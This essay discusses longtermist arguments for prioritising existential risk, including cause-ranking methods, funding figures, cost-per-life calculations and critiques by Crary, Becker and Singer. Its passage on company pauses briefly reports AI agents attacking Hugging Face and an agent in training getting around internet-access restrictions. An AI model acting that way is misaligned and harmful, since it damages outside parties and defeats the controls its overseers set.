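Humanity could survive and still cause great suffering. People slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering this causes may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent centuries. A civilisation that treated digital minds as we treat chickens could repeat the mistake on a far larger scale. Threats between rival powers, or a ruler who enjoys cruelty, could also lead to deliberately inflicted suffering.

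How much suffering would make the future worse than nothing depends on how heavily suffering counts. Suppose a share *q* of all resources produces suffering and the rest produces happiness, and each unit used to produce suffering is *w* times as bad as a unit used to produce happiness is good. The future is worse than nothing if *q* is above 1/(1 + *w*). With equal weights, more than half of all resources would have to produce suffering. If suffering counts 100 times as much, about 1% would be enough.

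If goodness has an upper limit and badness doesn't, the threshold falls almost to zero. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if a happy Solar System is already near the limit, extending that happiness to the other 10²² stars adds almost nothing, while filling them with misery would be over 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Survival is then bad in expectation if the chance of that misery is more than one in 10²². They use this to argue against defending maxipok with an upper limit on value, because maxipok would then recommend the opposite of what such a limit implies. Readers who ignore tiny probabilities can reject this conclusion, as they can reject the gambles in *Whether unlived lives and small probabilities should count*.

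Published estimates of the future's value are mostly positive. MacAskill's estimates are all above zero, ranging from under 1% to 10% of the value of the best feasible future. In *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive* (2018), Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued that future people who care about others will usually try to make things better, and that survivors could decide against settling space if it looked harmful. MacAskill and Assadi likewise expect far more people to maximise what is good than what is bad. They add that pain may be more intense than pleasure in humans only because warnings of sudden death had a greater evolutionary benefit, so other kinds of minds could feel joy as intense as our worst pain.

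These reasons support a positive estimate but don't prove it. Most suffering in factory farms comes from indifference rather than malice, so the rarity of sadists is only partly reassuring. The option of turning back would also help least in the worst futures, where the people who could stop the suffering would be the ones causing it. Those who give overwhelming priority to preventing suffering can accept every prediction and still conclude that the future's total value is negative.

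Preventing a catastrophe can be bad even if the average value of Flourishing is positive. If the values in the earlier example of well-run and badly run worlds were 25% and −5%, the average would still be 10%. But a world just rescued from catastrophe would be 95% likely to be badly run, so its expected value would be −3.5%. MacAskill and Trammell mention this possibility in a footnote. It depends on dangerous worlds also being cruel ones, and the threat of an asteroid isn't evidence that a world is either.

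None of this makes it acceptable to cause extinction. That would mean killing eight billion people, which almost every other moral view forbids. But a negative *F* does change which work looks best. In the model, one more percentage point of survival is worth *F*, so its value shrinks as the expected future gets worse and turns negative when *F* does. One more point of Flourishing is worth *S*, however good or bad the future would otherwise be. Someone who cannot tell whether *F* is positive therefore has more reason to prevent cruelty, tyranny and the abuse of digital minds than only to improve the odds of survival.

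## How the argument is used to set priorities

Few people choose a cause by estimating the value of the whole future. Charities and foundations that take the argument seriously usually compare problems on three measures:

- **Importance**, or scale, is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- **Tractability** is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources, such as a doubling, would solve.
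- **Neglectedness** is higher when a problem receives less money and work, because each extra dollar is then a larger proportional increase.

Multiplying a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good that an extra dollar does. Suppose that solving a problem would save a million lives, and that doubling the spending on it would solve 1% of it. If current spending is $100 million, doubling it would save 10,000 lives at $10,000 each. If current spending is already $1 billion, each life would cost $100,000.

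The value of survival enters through importance, which on the total view includes the lives of everyone who could have come later.

### Two influential rankings

80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people on using their careers to do good. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* places three problems almost equally at the top: losing control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. It ranks war between great powers, factory farming, global health and climate change lower.

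80,000 Hours has ranked AI first on its list of the world's most pressing problems since 2016, but until recently it wrote mainly about misaligned systems. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added more of the problems AI could cause. Some of these, such as the moral status of digital minds, have more to do with Flourishing than with Surviving. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that many companies want to build AGI but have no picture of a good society in which people live alongside trillions of AI systems.

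Engineered disease ranks above nuclear war as a priority mainly because fewer people might survive it. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters who estimate a 14% chance that a pandemic or bioweapon will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and an 11% chance that a nuclear war will. But it expects over half of humanity to survive even an all-out nuclear war, whereas an engineered disease could in theory kill more than 99%. If the war killed 40% of people and the disease 99%, the disease would cause only about 2.5 times as many deaths. The difference becomes enormous only if one also counts the future generations who would never exist if the last few survivors died too.

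The charity guesses that work on AI risk does about 100 times as much good as work on global health. It starts by estimating that AI risk receives less than 1% as much money as global health. If the two problems were equally large and each doubling of resources solved the same share of either, an extra dollar for AI would do 100 times as much good. The charity thinks that AI risk is larger but harder to reduce, and it keeps the figure of 100 as a compromise.

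Coefficient Giving, a large funder that changed its name from Open Philanthropy in 2025, uses the same three measures. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* explains that over the past decade the funder has put much more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, because it found tractability hard to predict. This change favours existential risk, because it is clearer what is at stake than how to reduce the risk.

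Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes how the funder divides its money among several moral and empirical outlooks it finds plausible, rather than giving everything to the cause that looks best. An older statement from the funder acknowledges that following a single best guess would mean funding only animal welfare, only catastrophic risks, or only global health. Applying the total view to 10¹⁶ future lives would leave almost nothing for malaria nets, so the funder lets the argument guide only part of its giving.

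The two rankings aren't independent evidence, because Coefficient Giving has been 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

### Where the money goes

The newest figures for AI and disease come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and those for global health come from GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). GiveWell looks for charities that save or improve lives at the lowest cost. Much less philanthropic money goes to preventing nuclear war, and the table's one recent sum for this cause comes from Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

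| Problem | Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Engineered and natural disease | Coefficient Giving | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| Nuclear war | Longview and partners | $10 million consortium | No figure |
| Global health | GiveWell | $418 million | Over $400 million by mid-year |

These commitments come from particular funders, and governments spend far more on some of these problems. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spent about $130 billion on preventing and controlling outbreaks in 2024, though probably less than $10 billion of that would help against the worst engineered diseases.

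Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion in giving across all causes in 2025, so AI safety and biosecurity together received at most about 40%. AI's share is probably rising. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also approved its largest grant in the field, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The funder is hurrying because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because organisations need time to hire before they can use more money well.

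As funding grows, AI safety becomes less neglected. Coefficient Giving's spending on it will have risen about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If the whole field has grown as fast, and each doubling of resources does the same amount of good, an extra dollar now does a sixth as much good as it did in 2024. The field is still small, with around 1,100 researchers in 2025, but a ranking based on its old budget would overstate how much good a new donation would do.

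### Whether the case needs the far future

If $100 billion cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it saves an expected 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. That is $1,250 per life, less than the $3,000 that 80,000 Hours cites as the cost of saving a child through GiveWell's best charities. But if the same money cuts the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, it saves an expected 800,000 people, at $125,000 each.

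The last column of the table shows how many present and future lives would have to be lost to extinction for the spending to match GiveWell's $3,000 per life saved.

| Cut in risk from $100 billion | Present lives saved | Cost of each | Lives that must be at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | $1,250 | 3.3 billion |
| 0.1 points | 8 million | $12,500 | 33 billion |
| 0.01 points | 800,000 | $125,000 | 333 billion |
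| 0.001 points | 80,000 | $1.25 million | 3.3 trillion |

The ranking starts to depend on future lives when $100 billion cuts the risk by less than about 0.42 percentage points. A cut of that size would save an expected 33 million people alive today, as many as the same money would save elsewhere at $3,000 each. For the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, the threshold is 0.0042 percentage points, or one chance in 24,000.

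Greaves and MacAskill's guess of 0.001 points per billion dollars is about a quarter of what is needed if only present lives count, so someone who accepts it also needs to count about 25 billion future people. If spending is ten times less effective than they guess, 333 billion lives have to be at stake, roughly three times the number of people who have ever lived.

Counting years of life instead of lives makes the test harder to pass. Malaria nets mainly save young children, who may have 60 years ahead of them, while the average person alive has about 40, so the threshold rises from 0.42 to about 0.63 points. It rises further if the catastrophe is decades away, because many people alive today would have died by then.

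80,000 Hours bases its calculation on people alive today. It finds it plausible that 10,000 people working on AI could reduce the risk by 1%, saving 80 million lives, or 8,000 each. It estimates that this is perhaps 20 times what one person could save by donating to global health throughout a career, which implies about 400 lives for the donor. But 80 million is 1% of humanity, so the risk would have to fall by a full percentage point, such as from 5% to 4%. If the 10,000 people instead reduced a 5% risk by a hundredth of its size, to 4.95%, they would save 400 lives each, the same as the donor.

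Nobody has evidence precise enough to show which row of the table is right. The benefit to people alive today can therefore justify putting AI first, but only for someone fairly optimistic about what the money achieves. Including the far future makes the ranking much less sensitive to that judgement, but the ranking then depends on all the assumptions about population, safety and moral value in the earlier sections.

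### What governments should pay

Governments can justify paying for much smaller reductions in risk than donors can, because they already pay far more to save a life. US agencies value saving a life at $10 million, so spending $100 billion is justified if it saves 10,000 Americans. In a country of 340 million, that means cutting extinction risk by about 0.003 percentage points, roughly 1/140 of the donor's threshold.

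Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley build on this difference in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They expect that a programme of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the risk of a disaster killing at least five billion people in the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If Americans died in the same proportion as everyone else, the programme would save at least 210,000 American lives in expectation, at under $2 million each. That is good value by the standards of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even though the calculation gives no weight to foreigners or future generations.

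The same programme would look expensive to a donor who counts everyone equally. It saves about five million people worldwide at $80,000 each, about 27 times GiveWell's price. Whether that is cheap depends on what else the money would buy, which is malaria nets for the donor and something like road safety for a US agency.

Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't act on the full longtermist argument, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices that voters never agreed to. They argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Citizens who care about humanity's future could still pay a modest amount more for measures that save few present lives, such as shelters from which survivors could rebuild.

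Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person. Spread over one or two decades, that is 5% to 10% of income a year.

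But people should pay that much only if the money removes the whole risk. Jones therefore adds a model in which spending reduces the risk by an uncertain amount. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises his estimate of worthwhile spending as at least 1% of GDP a year. He finds this much spending worthwhile in most cases he considers, even when people care nothing for future generations. If safety spending achieves very little, the best amount to spend can be zero.

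For the United States, 1% of GDP is around $300 billion a year, hundreds of times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Over ten years, that is $3 trillion. If each life is valued at $10 million, the benefits match the cost if the spending saves 300,000 Americans in expectation, which means cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points. To justify the spending on this basis, someone who puts the risk at 1% has to believe it would remove roughly a tenth of that risk.

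*The Economics of p(doom)* gives a much higher figure. Even at the low risk that the AI scientist Yann LeCun accepts, its ideal planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to make a good outcome certain. The paper concludes that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But no amount of alignment research can guarantee a good outcome, so the 10% measures how much people have to lose, not how much they should spend on the methods they actually have.

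All these calculations use a measure that agencies designed for small risks to value much larger ones. By this measure, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, and avoiding a 50% risk is worth $5 million, which almost nobody could pay. The method works best for modest programmes, and Shulman and Thornley apply it to programmes of that kind.

### Public appeals and the case for building

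Public appeals about superintelligence seldom rely on future generations. In a one-sentence statement from 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of three leading companies said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a much stronger statement, whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its introduction mentions better health and prosperity as benefits of AI tools. The dangers it lists include extinction and the loss of jobs, freedom and control, all of which would harm people alive today.

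In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Someone who cares only about present people could support all of this. So could someone who wants the benefits of superintelligence, since Amodei proposed controlling the speed of development rather than ending it. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

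Some companies have also tried short pauses. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it stopped most work with its most capable models after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These pauses were responses to particular failures and did little harm on any of the moral views discussed so far. They show that companies can stop when they choose to, but not that a company would stop for long while a competitor continued.

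The same companies cite the benefits of success as a reason to build. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that because the upside of AGI is so great, stopping its development forever would be neither possible nor desirable. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines AI achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. 80,000 Hours reports that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, would rather misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars than be late to superintelligence.

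A large upside doesn't by itself support building quickly. On the total view, a delay would leave nearly all of it intact, and people alive today are also better off waiting if the danger is falling fast enough (see *Whether to build superintelligence sooner or later*). A company also has to show that *its own* work makes a good outcome more likely. Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. That may be true of one company, but if every company believes it about itself, they all have a reason to race.

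### Present injustice

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary objects to the whole method of ranking. She argues that longtermists neglect people who are suffering now and do not examine the economic arrangements that harm them. Her main example is climate change, which rankings place below AI because it is unlikely to kill everyone, although it is already killing and displacing people and does the worst harm to racialised and Indigenous groups. She thinks nobody can recognise such injustice by adding up well-being from a detached point of view, because recognising it requires knowing the history that made some groups so vulnerable.

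Defenders can answer that the rankings haven't replaced help for people alive today. Coefficient Giving estimates that its health grants have saved over 100,000 lives, and in 2026 it is increasing both its support for global health and its work on AI. 80,000 Hours points out that philanthropists already give $6 billion to $10 billion a year to fight climate change, and that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expects severe damage but not the end of civilisation.

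This doesn't fully answer Crary, who objects to how people decide as well as how much they give. The three measures favour projects whose effects someone can estimate, which is hard to do for a movement for racial justice or land rights. But the measures don't exclude political change. 80,000 Hours praises campaigns that pressed hundreds of companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and Coefficient Giving was an early funder of the movement to change housing rules in American cities. Crary could reply that both efforts work within existing markets, and that groups funded by billionaires are unlikely to support anything that threatens the source of their money.

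The ranking of climate change can also be challenged on longtermist grounds. A commenter on the EA Forum suggests that a disaster that leaves survivors could be at least a tenth as bad as extinction, because they might never rebuild, or might have to face the same dangers again with fewer resources. If so, such a disaster would matter at least as much as extinction from AI if it were ten times as likely. Both this argument and the usual ranking depend on how bad and how likely such a disaster is compared with extinction from AI, and nobody knows either number.

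Crary also reports a more moderate objection from Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism. Singer doubts that this is a uniquely important time. He thinks helping people out of poverty and into education is about as likely as anything else to improve the course of history if it is, and will still have done good if it isn't. This choice is safer for a donor who has no idea how to reduce existential risk. The argument for it is less convincing if specific measures would work, since better schools would do little to stop a misaligned AI system that already exists.

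### Guesswork and the technology industry

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that longtermist conclusions are too sensitive to guesses, because tiny changes in probability lead to completely different policies. The calculation from present lives supports him. If the assumed effect of spending $100 billion falls from one percentage point to 0.01 percentage points, the spending goes from being one of the cheapest known ways to save lives to costing 40 times as much per life saved as GiveWell's best charities. Informed people might believe either assumption.

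Spending nothing to reduce the risk also rests on a guess, either that the risk is negligible or that nobody can reduce it. Dividing money among several worldviews, as Coefficient Giving does, limits the damage if one guess is wrong but doesn't make the guesses more accurate. 80,000 Hours concedes that progress is much harder to measure in AI safety than in global health, and that experts disagree radically about what to do.

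Becker also argues that talk of existential risk hides political choices. In his view, nuclear weapons and climate change are dangerous because of what governments and companies do, so it is a mistake to hope that technology will remove the danger. Crary argues that longtermism has succeeded because it suits rich donors. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was among longtermism's largest funders until it went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX's charitable fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview.

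The field that warns about AI has conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving said in its 2026 letter that it expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new donations, so the field may come to depend on fortunes made from AI. Some of the people the field tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. 80,000 Hours has helped people into such careers, and one of its success stories now leads a research team at Google DeepMind. Critics can say that these careers make the companies look responsible and help them build better products.

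The argument also motivates some of the industry's strongest opponents. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban what the leading companies are trying to make, which would destroy much of those companies' value. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. We would not expect this if the argument only served the industry. It can still serve the industry when a company uses it to present its product as the most important invention in history and itself as the only company that can be trusted to make it safely.

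### Extreme measures

Crary's most serious charge is that the argument makes preventing extinction so important that it "would justify almost any means". By Bostrom's arithmetic, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Someone who takes that literally could conclude that killing a million people to achieve such a reduction would be justified.

Crary grants that many longtermists reject violence, but thinks their theory gives them few safeguards against it. A review of *More Everything Forever* on the EA Forum replies that nearly all utilitarians think people should follow ordinary moral rules and be honest, because people who calculate the consequences case by case tend to make terrible mistakes. Violence in the name of safety would also discredit the cause and provoke retaliation, and nobody could be confident that it had reduced the risk.

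Those replies make extreme measures very unlikely to be right in practice. But they are claims about consequences, so large enough stakes could in principle outweigh the harms they describe. People who want to rule out such measures more firmly have to accept that some acts are wrong whatever their expected value, or put only some of their confidence in theories that add up well-being.

Counting only present lives greatly reduces the problem. Bostrom's reduction in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point is then worth 80 lives instead of 100 million, so nobody could use it to excuse mass killing. Cost-benefit analysis also stops a government from asking citizens to give up more than the protection is worth to them. Anyone who wants existential risk to come before every other cause, whatever the sacrifice, has to count the astronomical number of future lives again.
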